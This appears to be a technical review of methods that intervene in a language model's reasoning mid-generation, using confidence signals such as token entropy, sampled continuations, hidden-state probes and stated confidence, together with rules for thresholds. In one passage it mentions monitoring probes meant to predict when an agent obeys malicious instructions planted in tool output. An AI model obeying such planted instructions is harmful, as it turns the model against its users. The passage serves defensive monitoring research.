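# Intervening while a language model reasons: hints and sampling changes triggered by its confidence

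## What it means to intervene during generation

Intervening during generation means changing a language model's output while the model is still producing it. A program called the controller computes a confidence signal, a number meant to indicate how likely the model is to be right, and acts when that number crosses a threshold. It may insert text into the model's reasoning or change how the model picks its next words. The hope is to deal with a mistake soon after it occurs, before the rest of the answer depends on it. Most experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with roughly 2 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks are mathematics problems and question answering.

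### How a model produces text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it takes in the whole text so far (the prompt plus everything it has already written) and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j/T}}$$

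Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature, a number that the person running the model sets. The sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, then the cycle repeats. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and a temperature above 1 flattens it. By convention, temperature 0 means always taking the top-scoring token, which practitioners call greedy decoding.

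Token entropy measures how spread out the distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i \ln p_i$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln V$, when every token is equally likely. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (nats) |
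|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.97 |

The maximum entropy for three tokens is $\ln 3$, about 1.10. All three rows use the same logits, so raising the temperature adds no information about the problem. The first token is the most likely at every setting, but the sampler picks the others more often as the temperature rises. The third token comes up about once in 63 draws at temperature 0.5, once in 11 at temperature 1 and once in 7 at temperature 1.5.

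The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the earlier ones:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

*Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from this formula to explain why reasoning is fragile. Ordinary decoding only adds text and never revises it. Suppose a model is multiplying 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 is 320, when it is 340. It then adds 17 × 4 = 68 and gets 388 instead of 408. The addition is correct, but it uses a wrong number that is now part of the input. The model can write a correction later, and sometimes does, but the wrong line stays in the context and continues to influence what follows. If each of 100 steps had a 1% chance of an error and none were repaired, about 63% of runs would contain at least one error. Real models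 repair some of their errors, so that figure is a worst case.

Such repairs are possible because models write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Reasoning models learn in training to produce long traces, often thousands of tokens, and to end them with a special end-of-thinking marker, which a controller can detect. The controller can also write into the trace, and the inserted text affects what the model does next. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, let nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families reason up to that marker, inserted one sentence expressing either confidence or doubt, and let them continue. The models could then answer a question themselves or call a tool. In the median experiment, they called the tool on 20.6 percentage points more of the problems after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one.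 Cutting the trace and restarting it without a sentence changed the rate by a median of only 0.3 points, so the interruption itself had very little effect. These results do not show that a trace faithfully records how the model reaches its answer, but a controller only needs the inserted text to have an effect.

### The controller as a loop

A controller has four parts: a signal, a trigger, an action and a limit on how often it acts. They fit around the ordinary sampling cycle like this:

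```
text = prompt
temperature = default
used = 0

until the model ends its answer:
    logits = model(text)
    s = signal(logits, recent history)            # 1. signal
    if trigger(s) and used < limit:               # 2. trigger, 4. limit
        text, temperature = action(text)          # 3. action
        used = used + 1
        logits = model(text)                      # the text may have changed
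    append sample(softmax(logits / temperature)) to text
```

The signal can be token entropy or another measure, and some measures are computed over whole steps or from the model's internal state. The trigger is usually a threshold with extra conditions. The action may insert text, change the temperature, or delete the latest step so that the model tries it again. A controller that changes the temperature also needs a rule for changing it back, which the sketch leaves out. The limit may be a maximum number of interventions, as here, or a minimum number of tokens between them. Without a limit, a model that is still uncertain after the first intervention triggers a second and a third, and the trace fills with the controller's text.

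SRGen, a system built by Mu and colleagues, fits this scheme closely, with token entropy as its signal. Its trigger fires when the entropy of the next token is more than four standard deviations above the average of the previous 25 tokens, a rule strict enough to keep interventions rare without a separate count. Its action is to correct the model's hidden state (the internal numbers from which it derives the logits), which is more elaborate than inserting words. The system computes a small correction, uses it for one token and discards it. It finds the correction in three optimisation steps that aim to lower the entropy at that point while still fitting the text already written.

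On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, this method raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 49.3% to 61.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 76.7% to 82.7%. Each figure is an average of five runs, so the larger gain is 18 more correct answers in 150 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter model's gains were much smaller on AMC, another set of competition problems (0.2 points), and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (1.3 points).

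Three more familiar ways of improving answers work at other times. Prompting happens before the first token, so good and bad runs receive the same instructions. The placement of guidance also matters. In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) put guidance inside the reasoning of open DeepSeek R1 models. Compared with ordinary prompting, this raised accuracy at following instructions by up to 6.7% and improved reasoning about which of several instructions takes priority by up to 15.4%. Those results concern where guidance goes, but a controller must also decide when to give it.

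Checking afterwards requires a complete draft. In Self-Refine, a well-known example, the model criticises its own finished answer and rewrites it, so it must generate a draft, a critique and a revision. Mu and colleagues ran Self-Refine on the same four models as SRGen. On AIME 2024, it gained between 0 and 2.7 points, compared with 5.3 to 12.0 for SRGen. Finally, training can teach a model to correct itself, but this requires a training run and changes the model's parameters, which a controller does not. A developer can also combine the approaches by adding a controller to a model that has already learned to check itself.

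### Two precursors: FLARE and s1

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) described FLARE, a system that already had a confidence signal, a threshold and an action. It used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model, which drafts one sentence at a time. If every token in the draft has a probability above a threshold $\theta$, the system keeps it. Otherwise, the system turns the draft into a search query, fetches documents, places them before the prompt and has the model write the sentence again. The system never searches at $\theta = 0$ and searches for every sentence at $\theta = 1$.

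A draft can contain the error that the search is meant to fix. In the FLARE paper's example, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching for that sentence may return misleading pages, so FLARE removes the low-probability words from the query or has another model turn them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

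On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining two facts from Wikipedia, FLARE answered 51.0% of questions exactly right, compared with 39.4% with a single search at the start and 28.2% with no search. The trigger contributed little to this gain, since the score was already 48.8% when Jiang and colleagues searched for every sentence, using the whole draft of the upcoming sentence as the query. Searching with the upcoming sentence instead of the previous one helped most, as using the previous sentence scored 39.0%.

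Results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, better support acting selectively. A single search at the start lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. When Jiang and colleagues varied the threshold, accuracy began to fall once more than half the sentences triggered a search, which they attributed to noise from unneeded documents. FLARE gave no significant gain on two other datasets, one of short dialogue turns and one of long open-ended answers.

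Late in 2024 an open-source sampler called entropix popularised switching sampling methods according to entropy. The other precursor, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025), is better known and uses no confidence signal. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, then used a program to control the length of the model's traces. The program shortens a trace by inserting the end-of-thinking marker, and lengthens one by blocking that marker when the model is about to produce it and appending the word "Wait". In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to finish, but after "Wait" it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

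Enforcing a token limit from outside the model worked better than stating it in the prompt. When the limit was only stated in the prompt, the model kept to it in two of five test settings, and its best score on AIME 2024 was 40.0%. With enforcement, the model stayed within the limit in all five settings, and its best score was 56.7%.

The gain from "Wait" itself is small in absolute terms. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems solved to 17. Appending the word twice solved one extra problem, and it did not change accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy had leveled off by the sixth "Wait", and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

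Later results are even less encouraging. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that appending "Wait" can raise, lower or not affect accuracy, partly because models switch back and forth between answers. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), a Qwen3.5-4B model trained to reason within about 4,000 tokens wrote more after "Wait" was appended, but did not regain the usual benefit of longer reasoning. All these experiments append "Wait" whether the model was about to give a right or wrong answer, and a confidence trigger is meant to distinguish those two cases.

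### What access a controller needs

To run the full loop, a controller needs token probabilities to compute the confidence signal, at least in the signal's simplest forms. It also needs to be able to edit the reasoning trace, so it can insert or delete text, and to control the sampling settings, so it can change the temperature partway through generation. Some designs need less access. For example, s1 required only an editable trace.

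Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, on their own hardware has all three. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the model's raw reasoning to users and adds that the company's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

The leading hosted models are much more closed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top_p (a setting that excludes unlikely tokens) and token log-probabilities from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning switched off, but that leaves no trace to intervene in. Reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject requests to switch it off. According to the same guide, developers cannot see reasoning tokens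 through the API. They can pass earlier reasoning back to the model for continuity, but only as an opaque item.

Anthropic has similar restrictions. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and developers should omit the sampling parameters. For the preceding model, Claude Fable 5.1, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page states that temperature must be 1.0 or unset on Amazon's cloud service. Developers now get an error if they write the start of the model's reply, an older way of steering Claude, or if they change earlier messages and then send back the reasoning that followed them. Anthropic explains that developers see a summary of the reasoning and receive the full version as an encrypted copy, which they return unchanged.

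OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* documents the closest hosted substitute for inserting a hint. With the GPT-6 family, an application can send a new user message while a response is still running. The server finishes the current item, then starts a new response that takes the message into account. Nothing already written changes, and the application has no token probabilities for deciding when to send the message.

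Hosted open-weight models fall in between. Some commercial providers accept an edited trace, and Saxena and Upadhyay used such providers to insert their sentences into the traces of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. The shift in tool use between doubt and confidence was larger with these models, at 53 to 70 points, on 250 problems per task. They kept these results separate because they could not check as closely which model version and numerical precision a provider was running, or how it continued an edited trace.

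Outside researchers in late 2026 therefore cannot build the loop described here for the strongest closed models and have to rely instead on evidence from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

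## Choosing a confidence signal

A controller needs a signal that changes when the reasoning goes wrong, but no available signal measures this directly. Token probabilities show how uncertain the model is about the next token. Trial answers and sampled continuations show how settled the final answer is. Hidden-state classifiers and stated confidence estimate the chance of success, with mixed results. Researchers usually compare signals by AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

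### Token probabilities

Token entropy takes almost no extra compute, because the model already computes the probabilities. A related signal is the negative log-probability of the token that the sampler draws, $-\ln p(y_t)$. Entropy is the average of this value over all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In the three-token example at temperature 1, entropy is 0.83 nats whichever token the sampler draws, while the negative log-probability is 0.41 nats for the first token and 2.41 nats for the third. A controller can compute entropy before the sampler draws a token, but it can get the chosen token's log-probability only after the draw.

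Varentropy measures how much the negative log-probability varies around that average:

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{V_{\text{size}}} p_i \left(-\ln p_i - H\right)^2$$

Here $V_{\text{size}}$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Distributions with the same entropy can have different varentropy. Two tokens at 50% each give an entropy of 0.69 and a varentropy of 0. One token at 90%, with the other 10% spread evenly over a long tail of 39 tokens, gives the same entropy but a varentropy of 3.1. The entropix sampler used both measures to decide how to sample, but there is little evidence on whether varentropy helps find errors. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) and *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) both compare signals without including varentropy.

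Single tokens are noisy, so many designs average over a whole step or over the last $w$ tokens:

$$\bar{H}_t = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} H_i$$

The average negative log-probability is the logarithm of perplexity, another common signal. Averaging hides short spikes. If one token has an entropy of 2.4 and the other 63 in a window have zero, the 64-token average is below 0.04. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) measured confidence in a sliding 64-token window over traces from two mathematics benchmarks and a general-knowledge one. Confidence generally separated right from wrong answers best in windows near the end of the trace, when a controller can save the fewest tokens.

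Log-probabilities also convert poorly into percentages. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, converted the average log-probability of each step into a confidence between 0 and 1, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 grade-school arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. After the first step, one conversion gave every problem a confidence between 0.802 and 0.818, although the model solved only 63% of them. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, but with only eight points the trend is not statistically significant. A controller can still use the confidences to rank problems, but a rule such as "act below 70%" would never trigger.

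### Low confidence often marks a fork

The simplest controller treats an uncertain token as a probable mistake. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied uncertain tokens by having Qwen3-8B answer the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at temperature 1 and computing the entropy of more than a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672.

They then averaged the entropy for each token that occurred more than 100 times. Connectives such as "wait", "however", "since" and "thus" had the highest averages, along with words such as "suppose" and "assume" that open a line of argument. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas had the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because the choice of token at those points can lead the reasoning in different directions.

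To test whether this uncertainty is useful, the researchers set one temperature for tokens with an entropy above 0.672 and another for the rest, and varied one while holding the other at 1. Lowering the temperature for the high-entropy tokens hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it for the others. Raising it for the high-entropy tokens gave much better scores than raising it for the others, which could make the model write nonsense. This suggests that high entropy doesn't mostly mark coming errors, since lowering the temperature at those tokens should then have helped. But the experiment changed the temperature for all the high-entropy tokens at once, so it cannot show how many of them offer several sound ways to continue, and mistakes may still begin at some of them.

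SRGen lowers entropy on purpose, but only at rare spikes above the recent average, so it does not necessarily contradict this result. A fixed threshold of 0.672 would trigger an intervention about 1,000 times in a 5,000-token trace.

Entropy also rises when a model is about to check its own work. *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K problems and searched for phrases such as "Let me check" to find the steps in which the model reconsidered. The peak entropy of a step averaged 2.40 nats just before a reconsidering step and 2.03 nats before any other. The difference is half a standard deviation, so if the values are roughly normal, a random step that precedes a check has a higher peak than a random step that doesn't about 64% of the time. Interventions triggered by high entropy will therefore sometimes interrupt a model that was going to reconsider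 anyway.

Entropy can also fail in the opposite way, by not rising when there is an error. Goel and colleagues planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems, such as a number off by one or ten times too large, and had models with 3 to 8 billion parameters continue from there. For the instruction-tuned models whose scores they show, peak entropy had an AUROC of 0.500 at telling planted errors from clean problems, which is no better than chance. For Qwen3-4B with thinking switched on, the AUROC was 0.308, because the model was less uncertain when the context contained an error. Since the errors were planted, the test measures entropy after a mistake is already in the context and provides little evidence about entropy at the moment a model makes one.

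### Trial answers and sampled continuations

A controller can also ask what the model would answer if it stopped now. It copies the trace so far, appends a phrase such as "So, the answer is", and reads the probabilities of the possible answers. For a multiple-choice question with $J$ options, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, scale these so that they sum to 1:

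$$P(x_i) = \frac{p(x_i \mid \text{trace})}{\sum_{j=1}^{J} p(x_j \mid \text{trace})}$$

The signal can be the largest of these probabilities or their entropy. Each check uses a few tokens, and the original trace continues unchanged. Some rules for stopping a trace early use the same procedure.

Ozaki and colleagues asked for the answer once the reasoning was complete, on five multiple-choice datasets. Across seven models, the AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.60. They also found that phrases built from "option", "answer" and "wait" tended to go with high confidence, and "really stuck" with low confidence. When they told the models to avoid the phrases that raised confidence, the AUROC for Phi-4 mini rose from 0.509 to 0.711 with almost no change in accuracy, but for a reasoning model built on Qwen3 it fell from 0.604 to 0.566. The wording of a trace can therefore change this confidence signal without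 making the answer more likely to be right, which is a problem for a controller that inserts "Wait" itself.

A more expensive method lets the model finish several times from the same point and checks whether the answers agree. Zhao generated one solution per problem and cut it into steps. After each step $k$, the model wrote five completions of up to 150 tokens at temperature 0.7. If $\hat{p}_k(a)$ is the share of completions that end in answer $a$, the entropy of the answers is:

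$$H_k = -\sum_{a} \hat{p}_k(a) \ln \hat{p}_k(a)$$

The entropy of five answers is 0 when they are all the same, 0.50 when they split four to one, and 1.61 when they are all different. Zhao counted a solution as passing if this entropy never rose by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. On the 300 GSM8K problems, 221 solutions passed, and 68.8% of them were right. Of the 79 that failed, 46.8% were right, a gap of 21.9 points. The total fall in entropy from start to finish did not predict correctness.

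The size of the gap is uncertain. It ranged from 14 to 23 points when Zhao varied the completions' temperature, but from 5 to 14 points in three reruns with other random seeds. It was 11.5 points on the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems and 33.3 on MATH500. Zhao also reports that the result is the same for any tolerance up to 0.10, but this is weak evidence of robustness. Five answers can split in only seven ways, and the two closest entropies are 0.105 apart, so a tolerance in that range cannot change the result when all five completions yield an answer.

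The rule is a mediocre trigger for intervention. In the 300-problem run, a controller that acted on any rise would have intervened in 79 solutions, of which 42 ended wrong, and missed the other 69 failures.

In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) repeated the study with four models under a plan registered in advance. With Zhao's model, the gap was 9.6 points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH500. Counting the rises worked on every model and benchmark. On GSM8K, Zhao's model was 88.8% accurate with no rises and 47.1% accurate with three or more.

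Cochran also found that the entropy after the last step distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the steady-fall rule did, in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. Part of that advantage is built in, because the same five completions supplied both the entropy and the answer that Cochran graded. In a separate check on MATH500, he graded the original solution's answer instead, and the AUROC of the final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698. Even so, the final entropy is the best of these signals, but it is available only after the last step, which is too late to intervene in the reasoning.

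The study's only reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had steadily falling entropy in just 1.3% of its GSM8K solutions and 0.6% of its MATH500 solutions, so an alarm on any rise would go off for almost every solution. A 600-token limit cut many of its solutions short, which may have contributed to these low percentages, but long traces also have more steps at which the entropy can rise.

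The main obstacle to using this signal live is the extra computation. Zhao's solutions averaged 4.9 steps and required about 25 completions, or 1,500 extra tokens, per problem. Five complete solutions took about 1,390 tokens, so monitoring one solution took about as many tokens as writing five more. Cochran estimates that a 40-step trace would need about 205 completions. The controller must also either pause the trace while the completions finish or let it continue and react late. Checking only the first few steps requires less computation. Using two changes in entropy gave a gap of 16.7 points with 60% of the computation.

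### Classifiers on hidden states

A model's hidden state may already contain some of what these completions reveal. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) resampled from every token of a solution to see how the likely final answers changed, which can take millions of tokens per solution. They then trained a classifier to predict the mix of answers from the hidden state of the model, Llama-3.2 3B. Its error, measured by KL divergence (the mismatch between two distributions), was 0.11, against 0.19 for a classifier that used a different model's hidden states for the same text. This suggests that the hidden state holds information about the likely outcome beyond the text itself, but the test covered only ten questions.

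Such a classifier is often called a probe. In its usual form it is a logistic regression, which weights each number in the hidden state $h$ and turns the sum into a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Running it takes almost no compute. Training it requires labelled traces from the same model, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ do not carry over to another model.

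Probes vary widely in accuracy. Yan and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the start of reconsidering steps, subtracted the average for other steps, and measured how far a new hidden state points in the resulting direction. A classifier trained on these measurements predicted whether a GSM8K answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.850 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 0.772 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version and 0.564 for QwQ-32B. It beat a classifier that read the model's final layer, which scored 0.716, 0.736 and 0.555 respectively. Yan and colleagues interpret the direction as a measure of uncertainty. But they read it at the end-of-thinking marker, so the scores do not show that it could warn of a failure earlier.

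Detecting an error and predicting its consequences are different tasks. Goel and colleagues trained probes to recognise errors they had planted. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.98 on every model, but they were close to chance at predicting which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer. A controller that acted on them would intervene just as readily on errors the model was going to recover from as on errors that would lead to a wrong answer.

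*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a more favourable result for finished answers. A probe that read the model's state before any instruction to check the answer predicted, with an AUROC of 0.892, which mistakes the model would later detect. The probe did worse at predicting whether a revised answer would be right, scoring 0.614, while the model's visible signals, such as stated confidence, together scored 0.475. The second prediction is more useful to a controller, because intervening does not help when the model cannot fix the error.

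A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence affects what a model does. Gemma 3 27B answered factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. The researchers took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did, and used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as a direction for confidence. They then shifted the model's hidden states along this direction on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of them with the strongest shift towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

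This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but it may partly encode the choice of the fifth option rather than confidence, because the preference for abstaining helped to define it. The questions also needed no reasoning trace. Zur and colleagues studied a setting closer to the one a controller would face. They pushed Llama-3.2 3B towards a particular answer at different points in a solution and succeeded more often while the final answer was still open. In their main example, success dropped to nearly zero after a single word, "loss", settled the outcome. They examined only four solutions this way, but the pattern suggests that an uncertainty signal could also show when an intervention can still change the answer, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

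### Confidence stated in words

The easiest confidence signal to get from a closed model is a score that the model writes itself. The prompt can include an instruction to give a number from 0 to 100 at each step, or the controller can request the number in a separate call. Neither method needs token probabilities.

A model's stated confidence can be informative at the end of a task. Li and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters as research agents, which searched the web over many steps to answer difficult questions. Confidence stated at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85, better than entropy or perplexity. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining the signals did not improve early prediction. Li and colleagues attribute the weak early prediction partly to agents changing direction.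 On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, and confidence in an abandoned line of search is of little use for predicting whether the eventual answer is correct.

Smaller models do worse at stating their confidence. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence score in a fixed format, the models' scores collapsed to two values, and answers with either value were wrong about equally often. GPT-4o did better on the factual questions used by Kumaran and colleagues. Its stated confidence helped to predict when it would abstain, although it separated right from wrong answers less well than the model's token probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.90. Those probabilities came from one-token answers without a reasoning trace, which may be why they did so much better than the trial answers that Ozaki and colleagues requested after long reasoning.

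Training can make a model's stated confidence a better predictor of success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for confidence scores that matched the eventual outcomes of tasks in two text-based game environments and a simulated shop. The scores' AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But training also made the model's token distributions much sharper, and in two of the three environments token entropy then predicted success worse than chance. A signal that works on one version of a model may therefore fail or reverse after further training.

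### Step number and difficulty can pass for confidence

Many of these AUROC figures pool steps from different points in a trace, so a signal can score well just by tracking a step's position. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, found errors in 8.9% of steps in the first fifth of a trace and 46.0% in the last. On those two fifths alone, a rule that gives every late step a higher score than every early one has an AUROC of 0.73, even though it ignores the steps' content. In the same study, a probe for errors scored about 0.82, but a probe for whether a step came early or late reached 0.96 from the same hidden states, so some of the error probe's performance probably came from position.

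Hathidara measured the effect on agents. A predictor that used only the step number and the output length had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, and it matched or beat the trained confidence score in two of the three environments. After he removed the part of the score that these two numbers explained, the trained model's score still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81. The untrained model's fell to between 0.48 and 0.53, so its stated confidence contained almost no useful information beyond step number and output length.

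Problem difficulty causes a similar distortion. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates it out by splitting the pairs that AUROC compares:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs, each with one failed and one successful run, that come from the same problem. If there are 100 problems with ten runs each, and half the runs on every problem fail, $\lambda$ is only 1% and the pooled score depends almost entirely on comparisons between different problems. With one run per problem, the usual design, $\lambda$ is zero, so the score cannot show whether the signal tracks the progress of a run or only the difficulty of the problem.

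Bulut used public solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to rebuild an earlier probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when runs on all problems were pooled but 0.496 among runs on the same problem, and the same-problem figure stayed indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, up to token 512. A probe trained to compare runs on the same problem reached at most 0.556, and most of the usable signal came from three of the 22 problems. In a separate collection of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, the success rate of the other attempts at a problem alone predicted a solution's outcome with an AUROC of 0.873.

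Agents show the same pattern. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor given only each task's difficulty scored 0.945 overall but 0.500 among runs on the same task. Predictors that used data from the run scored 0.73 to 0.75 overall and only 0.50 to 0.54 within a task. The halfway scores of up to 0.60 that Li and colleagues report also pool easy and hard questions, so they may overstate how well the signal predicts the outcome of a particular run.

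A signal of difficulty is useful for deciding how many attempts to make at a question, but a controller cannot use it to decide when to step in, because it is high throughout a hard problem, even on runs that are going well. Hathidara therefore proposes comparing successful and failed runs of the same task at the same step number, which holds difficulty and position fixed.

AUROC pools all the steps in a reasoning trace and ignores their order, but order matters when a method checks steps as they are generated. A high risk score on a sound early step can make the method stop before it reaches the rest. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) studies a method that keeps a trace up to the first step that looks too risky. It proves that two signals can both have an AUROC of 1 and still lead the method to keep different amounts of the trace.

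The AUROC figures in this table pool different problems unless it says otherwise.

| Signal | Extra cost | Access needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy or log-probability | Almost none | Token probabilities | Wang and colleagues found high entropy at forks; Goel and colleagues found peak entropy no better than chance at detecting planted errors |
| Varentropy | Almost none | Token probabilities | Little direct evidence on errors |
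| Average over a window or step | Almost none, but a delayed reaction | Token probabilities | Most informative near the end of a trace |
| Trial answer | A few tokens per check | Token probabilities and an editable trace | Ozaki and colleagues: AUROC 0.50 to 0.60 after reasoning |
| Agreement among continuations | About 1,500 tokens per short problem | An editable trace | Zhao and Cochran found lower accuracy when entropy rose between steps |
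| Hidden-state classifier | Almost none to run, but needs labelled training data | Hidden states | Yan and colleagues: 0.56 to 0.85 at the end of thinking; Bulut: about 0.50 within a problem after four tokens |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens per check | Text only | Li and colleagues: 0.85 at the end, no more than 0.60 halfway |

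## Setting the threshold and limiting false alarms

AUROC measures how well a signal ranks cases, but a controller has to act at one threshold, and a signal with a high AUROC may still have no threshold that works well. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested classifiers that read the hidden state of a Qwen2.5-7B agent and predict whether it will obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. AUROC can be high despite such a result because it averages over every threshold, including many that would cause far too many false alarms to be usable.

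### Fixed, percentile and rolling thresholds

The simplest trigger compares the signal with a fixed threshold. *Less is More* (2025) adjusts the next-token distribution only where token entropy exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the method acted on 31.4% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's tokens and raised the model's average benchmark score from 61.7% to 70.2%. A standard version of the same kind of adjustment, applied to every token, reached 65.2%. Setting the threshold too low disturbs tokens the model was rightly sure of, while setting it too high leaves uncertain tokens unadjusted. A fixed threshold that suits one model or task may not suit another, because the usual level of entropy differs between them.

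A percentile threshold adapts to the signal's typical level. The developer runs the model on sample problems, records the signal and sets the threshold at, say, the 80th percentile, so that the trigger fires on the top 20% of tokens. Wang and colleagues used a threshold of this kind, 0.672, for Qwen3-8B on AIME problems.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) computes a new percentile for every problem. The model first writes 16 complete warm-up traces, and the method then stops any later trace whose confidence drops too low compared with them. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) spells out a variant. If $\bar{U}_r$ is the average uncertainty in the window ending at token $r$, the score of a trace up to token $t$ is:

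$$S_t = -\max_{r \le t} \bar{U}_r$$

The score can only fall as the trace grows, so one bad stretch is enough to stop the trace. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of the warm-up scores, only about one new trace in ten runs to completion. This suits a system that would draw hundreds of answers anyway, but a controller supervising one answer would have to generate 16 others to choose its threshold.

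A developer who has steps labelled right or wrong can also fit the threshold to them. *ExpSeek* (2026), a system for web-browsing agents, uses a step's entropy to predict whether the step is wrong, and sets the threshold where the predicted chance of an error is 50%. Refitting on resampled data gives a range of thresholds. The system never intervenes when a step's entropy is below this range, always intervenes when it is above, and intervenes with some probability when it is inside. The 50% point depends on how common errors are in the labelled data. If most real steps are right, training on equal numbers of right and wrong steps will set the threshold too low.

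A rolling threshold needs no calibration data, because it compares each token with the ones just before it. The trigger fires when

$$H_t > \mu_t + k\,\sigma_t$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy over the previous $N$ tokens. SRGen's trigger is this rule with $N = 25$ and $k = 4$. If recent entropy has averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold is 1.0, and a sudden 1.5 sets it off.

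The same rule goes quiet when the uncertainty lasts. Suppose entropy has been a steady 0.2, jumps to 1.5 and stays there. As uncertain tokens enter the window, they raise both the mean and the standard deviation:

| Uncertain tokens already in the window | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Does 1.5 fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | Yes |
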